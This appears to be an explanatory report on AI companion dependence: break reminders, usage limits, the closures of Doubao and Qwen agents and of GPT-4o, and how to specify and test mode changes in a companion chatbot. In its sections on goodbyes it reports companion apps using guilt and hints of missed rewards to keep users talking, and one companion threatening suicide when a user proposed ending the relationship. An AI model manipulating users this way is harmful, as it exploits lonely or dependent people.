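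When a system hands work back to people to keep them in practice, it matters which part they get. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hands-on control was mostly intact even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments. By analogy, a programmer gets little useful practice from retyping an agent's code, but tracking down a bug before asking the agent exercises the skills that supervision requires.

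The Polish study suggests that doing some work unaided may not be enough to preserve skill. After the software was introduced, doctors still did nearly half of the examinations the researchers counted (648 of 1,382) without it, yet the detection rate in unaided examinations fell. In Bainbridge's account, people develop working knowledge by using it and getting feedback about whether it was effective. The unaided examinations gave doctors practice, but a doctor who misses an adenoma usually gets no sign of it.

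Practising without AI on real patients also lowers the detection rate during that practice. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors worked without it on one day in five, the average rate would fall by about 1.6 points. If the software were out of order on one day in 50, and practice prevented a six-point loss on those days, practice would raise the average by only 0.12 points. This calculation leaves out any improvement in doctors' ability to notice the software's mistakes, but that improvement would have to be large to make up the difference.

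People can also practice while the system stays on. Margondai and colleagues describe software that prompts a doctor for a diagnosis, then reveals its own and shows where the two differ. The patient still gets the system's help, and the doctor gets feedback on every case. In experiments, similar designs have reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice, but they required more effort and left users less satisfied. No one has yet shown that they prevent a long-term loss of skill.

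A car would have to hand over the driving, because it can't have its driver steer first and then compare the result with its own. It should hand over in light traffic and good weather, while it can still take control back. One long spell would be better than several short ones, because each handover brings up to ten seconds of unsettled driving. Six two-minute spells would include up to a minute of it, compared with up to ten seconds in a single 12-minute spell.

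Handing work back to people also shows who can't do it, on an ordinary day when finding out does little harm. If a doctor misses three out of ten polyps on a set of practice recordings, the hospital can arrange more training and put someone else on call until the next test.

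## Do limits and withdrawals help dependent users or harm them?

Nobody keeps a record of how people fare after their chatbot tells them to take a break or their AI companion disappears, though a hospital can count the polyps its doctors miss when the software is off. Researchers who study mild limits mostly measure how quickly people stop, and those who study withdrawals mostly measure how upset people are in the first few weeks. Neither measurement shows whether anyone is better off a year later.

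### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

No published trial appears to have tested whether break reminders or "this is an AI" notices make dependent users less dependent. The closest experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), measured persuasion. Researchers randomly assigned 1,500 people to see an AI label, a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade them, or neither, before they discussed a policy issue with it. Among those who saw neither, 98% knew they had talked to a chatbot, so the label gave people almost no new information. The disclosure of intent reduced persuasion. Almost 30% of the people who saw neither notice later said they had seen an AI label, so asking users is a poor way to check whether they noticed a reminder.

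*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a field test of risk warnings inside ChatGPT and Claude conversations. Participants saw the warnings for only about a week, and the test could not establish whether their behaviour changed. The paper also cites evidence that people pay less attention to security warnings the more often they see them.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, think these notices could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their February 2026 opinion paper. Their argument starts from studies in which people became strongly attached to companions they knew weren't human. Many users confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment.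 It could also hurt isolated people by pointing out that their only source of support isn't human. In the most extreme case, they fear, a reminder could encourage thoughts of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, and they cite the final message of a young person who died.

The first step of this argument has the best support, and the 98% figure is consistent with it. The later steps are plausible but untested. Even if people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, they may not confide more each time a notice reminds them of this. A single message is also not enough to tell how often a reminder would be dangerous.

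Defenders of reminders can also reply that some users do lose track of what they are talking to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries described ChatGPT users who had lost touch with reality, and a plain reminder that they were talking to an AI might help some of them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't reject reminders altogether. They want researchers to find out when a service should send one and, as Michigan State University (2026) adds, what wording works best.

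Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's objection doesn't apply to reminders that are only about time, such as China's two-hour reminder. It applies most to China's notice about AI content, because that notice is required for users who seem excessively dependent. If the objection is right, those users are probably the most likely to be hurt by it.

### Pop-ups and daily limits on short videos

Short-video apps provide better evidence on whether an interruption makes people stop. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week of scrolling by 104 Android users in the United States and Britain. After 15 minutes of continuous scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube Shorts, the researchers' app chose one of three interventions at random: a pop-up suggesting a break, dark spots that gradually covered the screen, or vibrations that grew stronger. The spots and vibrations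 reached full strength after three and a half minutes.

| Intervention | Median time until people stopped | When users' ratings had clearly dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 7 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Vibration | 28 seconds | 66 seconds |
| Dark spots | 56 seconds | 163 seconds |

The ratings combined measures such as usefulness, satisfaction and sense of control. People who stopped soon after the pop-up rated it well, while those who carried on for a minute or more before stopping rated it worse. Impulsive people rated the pop-up as more effective than the spots, and people with low self-control stopped sooner for the pop-up than for the vibrations. The people who most needed help responded better to a blunt message, which is a problem for designers who favour subtle friction.

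Every participant got an intervention, so the study can't show how many would have stopped anyway. Half of the sessions with dark spots ended within 56 seconds, although 90% of the spots appeared only in the last 30 seconds of the build-up. Many of those people were probably about to stop. Participants also earned about 50 pence for each questionnaire, which appeared only after they stopped scrolling. In 13.7% of cases, the next session long enough to trigger an intervention began within five minutes of the end of the previous one.

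A pop-up can therefore end a session without reducing the day's total use by much. In 2023 TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could extend by entering a passcode. According to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. That average could hide a larger effect on a few people, since it would fall by the same 1.5 minutes if one teenager in 50 cut 75 minutes and nobody else changed. But an average of 107 minutes does show that most teenagers did not treat 60 minutes as a limit.

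### What China's gaming limits can show about chatbots

A legal limit that companies must enforce should be a stronger test than one users can lift by entering a passcode. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays. David Zendle and colleagues analyzed about seven billion hours of playtime from Chinese accounts in a 2023 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell. After the rule took effect, an account was 1.14 times as likely as before to be played heavily in any given week.

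The data did not include players' ages, so a rise in heavy play among adults could have hidden a fall among minors. Suppose minors held a fifth of the accounts and played heavily as often as adults before the rule. If the rule halved their heavy play, the overall rate would drop by 10%, unless adults played more at the same time. The data also came from only one segment of the games industry, and from before China tightened the limit in 2021 to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

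The result is good evidence that a national limit doesn't automatically reduce heavy use. Limits on chatbots could easily have the same problem, because a teenager can borrow a parent's account, and a user who reaches the limit on a companion app can ask a general-purpose chatbot to play the same character.

But the analysis measured hours of play, so it can't show whether players would have been happier or healthier if the limit had worked. Games are easier to replace than a companion that remembers two years of someone's life. A cap on chatbots could therefore be more effective, because users can't get quite the same thing elsewhere, or it could lead users to try harder to get around the cap. A player can also wait until Friday for a game, but someone in crisis can't wait that long to talk.

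### Companions that resist a goodbye

A limit may also fail because the product pressures the user to keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Five of the six used manipulative appeals, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes. Some replies made the user feel guilty, and others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger drove the extra messages more than enjoyment did.

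Long-term users describe stronger pressure. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers found some participants by contacting people who had posted publicly about their companions, so the interviews are evidence that this happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

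These findings complicate any test of a reminder. If a pop-up suggests a break and the character then begs the user to stay, a user who keeps talking may be responding to the character. Testers would have to remove the pleading first to measure the reminder's own effect. China's exit rule already bars providers from prolonging a conversation this way.

Restricting a companion's pleas for the user to stay is also easier to justify than restricting the user's hours, since it takes away no conversation that the user wants. Chen and Hiniker cite a precedent from online dating, where Match Group used notifications about supposed admirers to draw people into its services. The US Federal Trade Commission obtained a permanent order restricting the company's deceptive advertising. However, some users may like a companion that says it will miss them, and a regulator would have to distinguish an affectionate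 goodbye from an attempt to stop them leaving.

### The closure of companions on Doubao and Qwen

The largest recent withdrawal took place in China in July 2026. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and Alibaba's chatbot Qwen had let users build "agents", custom characters with their own personalities and voices. Some users modelled them on game characters, former partners or dead relatives. Users had created more than eight million agents on Doubao by 2024.

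TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) reports that both companies announced the closure on Saturday 4 July. On 15 July, the day China's rules on companion services took effect, existing agents stopped working and users could no longer create new ones. Users had 11 days' notice. Tencent had already disabled similar features on its chatbot Yuanbao in June.

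Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, an article for the state-owned Global Times, that Doubao called the closure a "product adjustment". Users could view and export their agents' settings and chat history until 15 October, when the company was due to delete the data permanently. They could also move characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, though many doubted that the copies would behave like the originals because the two apps don't share servers.

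Qwen's and Doubao's agents stopped responding on the same day, but reports disagree about what Qwen users could save afterwards. TechNode described a viewing period until 15 October on both platforms, while Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reported three months for Doubao and an immediate shutdown at Qwen.

NDTV Profit spoke to Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student who had exchanged 280,000 messages with her virtual boyfriend in about 14 months, or roughly 650 a day. She had spent days crying and said she had felt unable to go on living. Evangeline Qi, 24, was extracting her companion's memories with a friend's help to rebuild him elsewhere. Lumi Yu, 21, instead planned to take up hobbies and never again invest her feelings in an AI tool, partly because withdrawal was so painful.

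Two users who spoke to Sixth Tone show why it is hard to say whether the closure helped. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate who at one time talked to her agent for more than five hours a day, credited it with pulling her out of self-doubt. A woman surnamed Chen had built an agent from recordings of her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She had become addicted, and the agent had made her cling to the past. The closure seemed more likely to help her than Li, but she grieved, moved her data to Maoxiang, and paid for another version on a third platform. She was also willing to pay Doubao to bring the original back.

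Journalists' accounts of the closure establish that it caused some people severe distress, but they can't show what happened to most users. Journalists look for people with a story to tell, and they are unlikely to report on someone who started going to bed earlier after losing an agent.

Wang Jiang, head of the China Cyberspace Research Institute, made the official case for tighter rules in an article for the internet regulator. He argued that companion services comfort people but draw them away from real relationships, and that long use can cause addiction and weaken empathy and the ability to handle disagreement. A Tencent Research Institute survey of young internet users gives him some support, because about 23% reported regular or habitual reliance on AI. The survey doesn't show that this reliance harmed them or that removing the AI would help.

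The rules did not require companies to close companion services for adults. NDTV Profit attributed the decision to close them partly to the work of supervising use and complying with the law. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said the agents carried high risk and earned little. The closures are therefore better evidence of how companies react to a burdensome rule than of how users would fare under it. A law meant to add reminders and safeguards may instead lead a company to shut down a product that earns too little to justify the work of complying.

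Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, wants better regulation of platforms instead of bans. If a shutdown can't be avoided, she thinks users need ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters elsewhere. She told Sixth Tone that people recover only when others acknowledge their grief. Moving a character might ease the loss, but it also preserves the attachment that worries officials. Allowing the move is reasonable for someone like Li, who thought her agent was helping, but harder to defend for someone like the woman who had recreated her ex-boyfriend.

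### GPT-4o and earlier companions

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. On 7 August 2025 it replaced the model with GPT-5 for most users, then restored access within days after protests. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, which it did. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to adapt their work and preferred the model's conversational style. By the second withdrawal, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), which would be 800,000 people if ChatGPT had 800 million users.

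People objected for different reasons. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts on X from only 381 accounts during the week of the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Posts about losing the choice of model were more likely to demand rights, which suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change.

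A longer notice period did not prevent protest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the February retirement, despite about two weeks' warning. This is weak evidence against giving notice, because the second removal was permanent and the protesters were already organised. Most people who posted under the campaign's hashtag wanted to keep the model, and only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives or ways to switch.

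While GPT-4o was still available, OpenAI also introduced a mode change meant to protect vulnerable users. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Such interventions were the main subject of about 8% of the posts. After the retirement, developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. But according to Wu, the company four days later removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT and left an older one from November 2024.

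*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (Kelly, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "zombie AI" for a system that remains available but has lost its familiar personality. The companion app Replika became an example in 2023, when its owner temporarily removed erotic role-play and many users no longer recognised their companions. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that the share of negative Reddit posts rose after the change and stayed higher for nearly a month. In a survey, users who saw a greater change in their companion's identity reported more mourning and worse mental health. People who were already unwell may have been quicker to see a change, so the survey can't establish which came first.

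When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death, according to research by Jaime Banks that Lai summarises. Users who thought their companion could be moved tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to the app grieved for it as dead.

### Grief in the first weeks, and what comes after

None of this evidence follows people for long.

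| Withdrawal | Main evidence | Time covered after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's role-play, 2023 | Reddit posts and a survey soon afterwards | About a month |
| GPT-4o, first removal, August 2025 | Posts on X | One week |
| GPT-4o, retirement, February 2026 | Posts on X | Six and a half weeks |
| Doubao and Qwen, July 2026 | Press interviews | Seven weeks |

Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared, or who were at risk of losing them. Users reported crying, insomnia, anxiety and symptoms of depression, largely in interviews and online posts and without clinical diagnoses. Some people recovered their self-control and turned back towards friends and family, while others remained in unresolved grief. The review could not establish how many people had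 each outcome, and it recommends studies that follow people over time using validated psychological scales.

Nobody appears to have measured the long-term outcome of losing an AI companion. Early distress can't show whether the loss helped or harmed someone, because both sides of the argument expect distress. People who lose a harmful attachment may feel terrible for a month and then see more of their friends, while people who lose their only support may feel just as bad at first and then withdraw further. Their posts on the day of the shutdown could look the same. Even in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where the relationships lasted only four weeks, separation distress rose as the end approached.

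Kelly and colleagues mention one result that seems to go further. They write that some users of Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot, improved within two weeks on a programme but became more depressed again after it ended abruptly. They give no figures, and they caution more generally that returning symptoms may reflect a relapse, the loss of support or a treatment whose benefits would have faded anyway. Woebot also delivered a course of therapy, which is quite different from acting as a romantic partner.

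Human therapy offers some indirect evidence about how to end a relationship. In a qualitative study that Kelly and colleagues cite, clients who agreed with their counsellor on when to stop felt better prepared than those whose counsellor ended the sessions. But clients who agree to stop have often already improved, so the agreement may explain only part of the difference.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that chatbot conversations may make people lonelier. Supporters of withdrawal can cite this as evidence that using chatbots may be harmful, but it doesn't show that taking one away makes people less lonely. A user who spent two years with a companion chatbot may have lost touch with friends, and those friendships won't resume as soon as the app closes.

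### What a fair test would need

A fair test would randomly assign dependent users to a reminder, a daily cap, a gradual taper or no change, then follow all of them for several months after the limits end. Without a no-change group, researchers couldn't tell the effects of the limits from ordinary changes in people's lives. Without the follow-up, they might mistake a temporary drop in use for a lasting one. For example, someone might go from five hours a day to two under a cap, but a week after the cap ended, they might be back to five hours a day.

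The researchers would need to record chatbot use across all of a person's apps, not just the one with the limit. Hours of use alone would not be enough, so the main outcomes should include loneliness, time spent with other people and the ability to cope on a bad day. Guingrich and Graziano provide a partial model, since they measured loneliness and self-esteem before their trial and every week during it.

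Size would be a problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

*n* = 16 ÷ *d*²

people in each group. For a small effect of 0.2, that is 400 people per group and 1,600 in all. If 30% dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 2,300.

Finding enough dependent users is harder. If 0.15% of users are dependent, researchers would have to screen about 1.5 million to find 2,300, so they would probably need a large provider's help. They also couldn't rely on an automatic detector alone. If 12% of the people it flags are dependent, as in the earlier example, and the limits do nothing for the rest, the average effect shrinks from 0.2 to 0.024. The trial would then need about 28,000 people per group. Interviewing people before they join, to confirm that they are dependent,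 would be much cheaper than recruiting that many.

Ethics would limit the test as well. Researchers shouldn't suddenly cut off a suicidal user's access, and an independent committee should be able to halt any part of the trial that is causing harm. If researchers excluded everyone at high risk, though, the results would not apply to the people who most worry regulators. One compromise would be to include high-risk users only in the reminder, taper and no-change groups, with a clinician checking on them regularly.

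A company that has already decided to close a companion service could study how the closure affects users without making anyone's loss worse. It could choose half of its adult users at random and keep their companions running for three more months. Researchers would compare the two halves just before the second closing date. The users who still had companions would know that the end was coming, and some would already be grieving, so the comparison would probably understate the harm of the closure. Doubao kept its users' data for three months after switching the agents off. If regulators had allowed it and the company had kept half of the agents running for that time, researchers could have compared users who had lost a companion with similar users who had not.

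## How a mode change is specified and tested

Nobody has run such a trial, so a provider that sets limits now has to guess some of the numbers. It can still specify them precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the product follows them, and revise them when there is better evidence.

### A specification for a companion chatbot

The illustrative specification below describes four modes of an invented companion chatbot for adults. Normal mode has no special limits. In reminder mode the chatbot suggests breaks, in reduced mode it is less warm, and in human-contact mode a staff member joins the conversation.

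| | Reminder | Reduced | Human contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured signal | Total use in the past 24 hours | Daily dependence score from 0 to 1 | Crisis detector's reading of each message |
| Entry threshold | 2 hours | 0.7 or higher | One message that suggests a plan for suicide or self-harm |
| Exit threshold | Under 1.5 hours | Below 0.5 | A trained staff member closes the case |
| Minimum stay | 6 hours | 7 days, with a staff review after 28 | 24 hours, so that staff can check back |
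| Action | Suggest a break, and repeat after each further hour of use | Use a plainer style and send no unprompted messages | Show a crisis line, connect a staff member within 2 minutes, and use only clinician-written replies until then |
| Who may override | The user can dismiss each notice | A trained reviewer, at the user's request | The user can leave or decline help, but only staff can end the mode |
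| If the signal is missing | Use a timer that starts when the app opens | Keep the current mode for 3 days, then have staff check | Show the crisis line on every screen and send messages with listed keywords to staff |

The reminder counts all use in the past 24 hours, so a ten-minute break doesn't reset it. Reduced mode has no daily cap because most of the people a detector flags may not be dependent, and a plainer style harms them less than a lock-out. A single message is enough to trigger human contact because a missed crisis is far worse than an unnecessary call from staff.

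The provider also has to decide what happens when two conditions hold at once. In this design, human contact takes priority over reduced mode, and reduced mode over reminders. A minimum stay delays only a return to a less strict mode. If it also delayed a move to a stricter one, someone who entered reduced mode on Monday and wrote about suicide on Tuesday would wait six days for human contact.

When a score is missing, the last row keeps the user in their current mode for three days, which gives engineers time to fix the fault. ISO/IEC class uncertain states as unsafe, which might suggest treating a missing score as a high one. If the scoring software failed for everybody, however, that rule would put every user into reduced mode overnight, while treating missing scores as zero would release every dependent user from it. The fallback for the crisis detector starts immediately because three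 days would be far too long in a crisis.

### Hysteresis and minimum stay

A dependence score will vary from day to day because people have quiet days and detectors make mistakes. The table shows one user over ten days under three versions of the rule for reduced mode.

| Day | Score | Single threshold at 0.7 | Enter at 0.7, leave below 0.5 | The same, with a seven-day minimum stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
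| 1 | 0.64 | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 2 | 0.72 | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| 3 | 0.66 | Normal | Reduced | Reduced |
| 4 | 0.74 | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| 5 | 0.48 | Normal | Normal | Reduced |
| 6 | 0.71 | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| 7 | 0.67 | Normal | Reduced | Reduced |
| 8 | 0.58 | Normal | Reduced | Reduced |
| 9 | 0.55 | Normal | Reduced | Reduced |
| 10 | 0.46 | Normal | Normal | Normal |

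With a single threshold, the companion changes mode six times and is warm one day and plain the next. Using a lower threshold for exit (hysteresis) cuts this to four changes. The minimum stay then prevents two of those four, which the quiet fifth day would otherwise cause.

The right gap between the thresholds depends on how noisy the score is. Suppose a user's true level is exactly 0.7 and the daily scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.08. With a single threshold at 0.7, each day's score is equally likely to fall on either side, so the companion changes mode about 15 times a month. With a separate exit threshold of 0.5, the companion leaves the mode only when the score falls 2.5 standard deviations below the true level, which happens on about one day in 160.

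The gap also delays people who have improved. If the same user's true level drops to 0.6 and stays there, they still need a score below 0.5 to leave. After the minimum stay ends, they would wait nine or ten days on average for such a score.

A seven-day stay in reduced mode is useful because it covers a whole week, and many people use a companion differently at weekends. But one freak score then puts a user in reduced mode for a week. A provider could reduce this risk by requiring a three-day average of 0.7 for entry. For someone whose true level is 0.6, this lowers the chance of wrongly qualifying on a given day from about 11% to 1.5%, if the daily errors are independent. However, people who need the change would get it a day or two later.

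Requiring a system to stay in each mode for a minimum time also makes it easier to test. ISO/IEC recommend that each state last long enough for testers to examine it, that qualified people be able to observe it, and that a defined set of operations lead into it. A mode that lasts an afternoon and leaves no record doesn't meet the first two recommendations.

### When users don't know which mode is active

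Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a system is in one mode but it is in another. The pilot flying Air France 447 may have relied on stall protection that the aircraft no longer had. A companion user who has never heard of reduced mode may decide that the character has lost interest in them, which could hurt more than the change itself. In human-contact mode, a user might think they are confiding in software when a member of staff is reading, or that a person is there when nobody has answered yet.

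The specification should require a message whenever the mode changes, stating the new mode, the reason for it and the earliest date it can end. A label should stay on the screen afterwards. Ordinary software should write both, because the companion's language model may lack accurate information about its own mode and may pretend to be in a different one if a user asks.

To test for confusion, researchers can ask users what the companion will do next, for example whether it will start a conversation tomorrow. Asking whether they noticed the label is less reliable, because some people in the transparency experiment remembered a label they had never seen.

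### Insulin pumps that kept leaving automatic mode

People with type 1 diabetes have already used a device that changed mode too often. A hybrid closed-loop insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and automatically adjusts the background supply of insulin, while the wearer still enters meals. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first such pump the US regulator approved, did this in Auto Mode. When the pump couldn't safely adjust the dose, for example because sensor readings were doubtful, it switched to Safe Basal, a reduced mode with a fixed insulin rate.

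If the problem lasted 90 minutes, the pump left Safe Basal and went back to manual control, according to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*. Some alarms, including one for high glucose, also ended Auto Mode and required the wearer to act and check their blood glucose. On the later 770G, an alarm that reset the pump switched Auto Mode off altogether. Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard™ Auto Mode* explains that the wearer then had to turn it on again and wait out a five-hour warm-up.

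Each of these rules is sensible by itself, since a pump that doses on a false reading can cause dangerously low blood sugar, but together they made the pump tiring to live with. About 33% of adults had stopped using the 670G system after 12 months and 30% of children after six, according to the review *Closed-loop systems*. The main reasons were sensor alerts, excess alarms, and having to calibrate the sensor with finger-prick tests. Another review, *New closed-loop insulin systems*, also lists the effort of staying in Auto Mode. People who kept using the system often used Auto Mode less over time. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, children spent 78% of their time in automatic mode after four weeks but 63% after six months.

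Medtronic redesigned the algorithm to leave automatic mode less often and to correct high glucose by itself every five minutes. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the new version in 157 people over about 90 days. Participants spent 94.9% of the time in automatic mode and left it 1.2 times a week. In the main trials of the earlier 670G, the median time in automatic mode was between 76% and 88%, depending on age. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* found that 4,120 users of the newer pump spent 94.1% of the time in automatic mode and left it 0.9 times a week. The pump itself started only about one exit every two and a half weeks (0.4 a week).

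These figures can't show how much of the improvement came from fewer exits. The trial had no comparison group, and 82 of its 157 participants already used a hybrid closed-loop system, so it probably included few people who had given up on one. Participants may also have stayed in automatic mode because it now controlled their glucose better. But the looser rules did not visibly reduce safety. Time with low glucose fell from 3.3% to 2.3%, and nobody had a severe low or a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood during the 90 days.

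A safeguard can't protect people who stop using it because it exhausts them. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* suggests monitoring how often people leave automatic mode in the first one to three months, because this may identify early on who is having difficulty. The provider of an AI companion could likewise count each new user's mode changes.

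A companion app's provider would have to interpret departures differently, though. Someone who stops using a pump's automatic mode usually loses a medical benefit, but someone who leaves a companion app may be better off, or may have moved to one with no limits. The provider needs to ask a sample of people why they left before it concludes that its thresholds are too tight.

### Using hazard analysis to find missing requirements

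Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding requirements that a designer might otherwise miss. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Finally, they identify how each control action could be unsafe and what might cause it to be unsafe.

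Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to coding agents inside an AI company. One of their hazards is an AI system working on a problem outside its "validated operational profile", the range of conditions for which someone has shown that it works. They turn this hazard into three requirements:

- The company must define the profile and keep the system within it.
- If the system is outside the profile anyway, it must detect this and either halt or move to a degraded mode with closer oversight, until someone reassigns the task or validates the system for it.
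- If harm has already followed, someone must quarantine the results, redo or check the work, and redraw the boundary.

The second requirement matters for a companion whose makers tested the dependence score only on adults writing in English. If a user switches to Portuguese, the score may mean very little, but without this requirement the software would keep producing a precise-looking number every day. The software should detect the change of language and treat the score as missing, which leads to a staff check after three days.

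STPA sorts unsafe control actions into four types. Here they are for the move into reduced mode:

| How the change could be unsafe | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when a user needs it | A dependent user only talks by voice, which the detector ignores | Score voice conversations too |
| It happens when it does harm | The companion turns plain in the middle of a crisis | Block the change while human-contact mode is active |
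| It happens too early, too late or out of order | The score reaches 0.7, but a backlog delays the change for two weeks | Make the change within 24 hours, and alert staff if it fails |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | One quiet day ends it, or a wrongly flagged user stays in it for months | Set a minimum stay of 7 days and a review after 28 |

The specification already included the minimum stay, the 28-day review and the priority for human contact, but the scoring of voice conversations and the 24-hour deadline are new. Delays are especially easy to overlook because every part may be working. Carlucci and colleagues give the example of a safety team that shuts an agent down too late. The team may have recognised the danger in time but waited for approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue.

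They also examined the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, and found a named role with authority to expand a model's use but none with authority to restrict it. Similarly, in the illustrative specification, a reviewer can release a user from reduced mode early, but nobody can place a user in reduced mode if the score is wrongly low.

Another of their constraints forbids technical or operational dependencies that would prevent a safe shutdown. They had the company's own infrastructure in mind. If the constraint also covered the users of a companion app, the provider would have to keep their dependence low enough that it could close the service safely at any time. Probably few popular companion apps could meet that standard.

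STPA gives no basis for choosing the numbers, such as 0.7 rather than 0.6. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards. They also chose not to rank the hazards they found, because they lacked data on how often each one occurs.

### Checking exits, faults and delays

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system follows its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what people need. ISO/IEC TS 8200 has a clause on both. The clause covers functional and non-functional testing, then validation before and after the system enters use. Two annexes give examples of the records to keep.

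Verification can start before anyone writes the chatbot's software. The specification is a finite state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them, so a program can check every combination of conditions. There are four modes, the minimum stay has either ended or not, and the signal is either available or not, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Each should have a route back to normal mode that doesn't rely on something that may be absent.

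This check reveals a flaw in the table. Only a staff member can end human-contact mode, so if nobody is on duty, a user could be left with clinician-written replies indefinitely. The provider needs a second team on call and an alarm for any case that nobody has answered.

Programmers can also misjudge what is enough to trigger a change. ISO/IEC distinguish a sufficient condition, which causes a change by itself, from a necessary one, which must hold but may not be enough. A score below 0.5 is necessary for leaving reduced mode but not sufficient, because seven days must also have passed.

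Some mode changes will fail partway. ISO/IEC describe a system that returns to its original state and then either retries or stays there. This works well when a system fails to move from reduced mode back to normal. But if a handoff to a human fails, returning to ordinary chat would leave someone in crisis without help. Testers should disconnect the staff queue and confirm that the system still shows the crisis line.

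They should also feed in bad data on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. The software can easily detect a missing score or an impossible one, such as 1.4. A frozen score is more dangerous because it looks valid. If the detector reports 0.3 every day while a user's hours triple, nothing in the specification triggers reduced mode. A sensible extra rule would treat an identical score on three active days as missing.

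The promise to connect a staff member within two minutes needs a stopwatch. An average would hide the slow cases, so testers should ask what share of handovers meet the limit. To be 95% confident that at least 99% do, they need *n* successful runs in a row, where

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

The smallest such *n* is 299. Some runs should take place at night and on public holidays, and some should start close together, as the requests to Waymo's remote staff did during the power cut.

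### Simulated users and silent running

None of those tests shows whether the companion changes mode for the right people. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in research published on 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Dependence grows over many conversations, so a test for it needs to run longer than one conversation.

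To test a mode change in a companion chatbot, testers can have a second language model play the user from a script. The character might start by chatting for ten minutes on weekday evenings, then over 60 sessions visit more often, cancel plans with friends and begin to call the companion the only one who understands. Because the testers wrote the script, they know when dependence passes the threshold they chose and can count how many sessions later the mode changes. They also need characters who should not trigger the change, such as a novelist drafting love letters or a student whose use doubles before exams.

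Simulated users behave the way their designers believe dependent users behave. If the designers built the detector on the same beliefs, it will do well in the test but may still miss a real user who becomes dependent without obvious signs.

Silent running can reveal some of those misses. The software reads real users' data and records every change it would have made, without making any. It should run for at least two months, since the specification includes a 28-day review. The provider can then interview a sample of flagged and unflagged users who consent. The provider also learns how much review work to expect. The detector in the earlier example flagged 11,335 people out of a million, and reviewing them all at 20 minutes each would occupy about 100 staff for a week.

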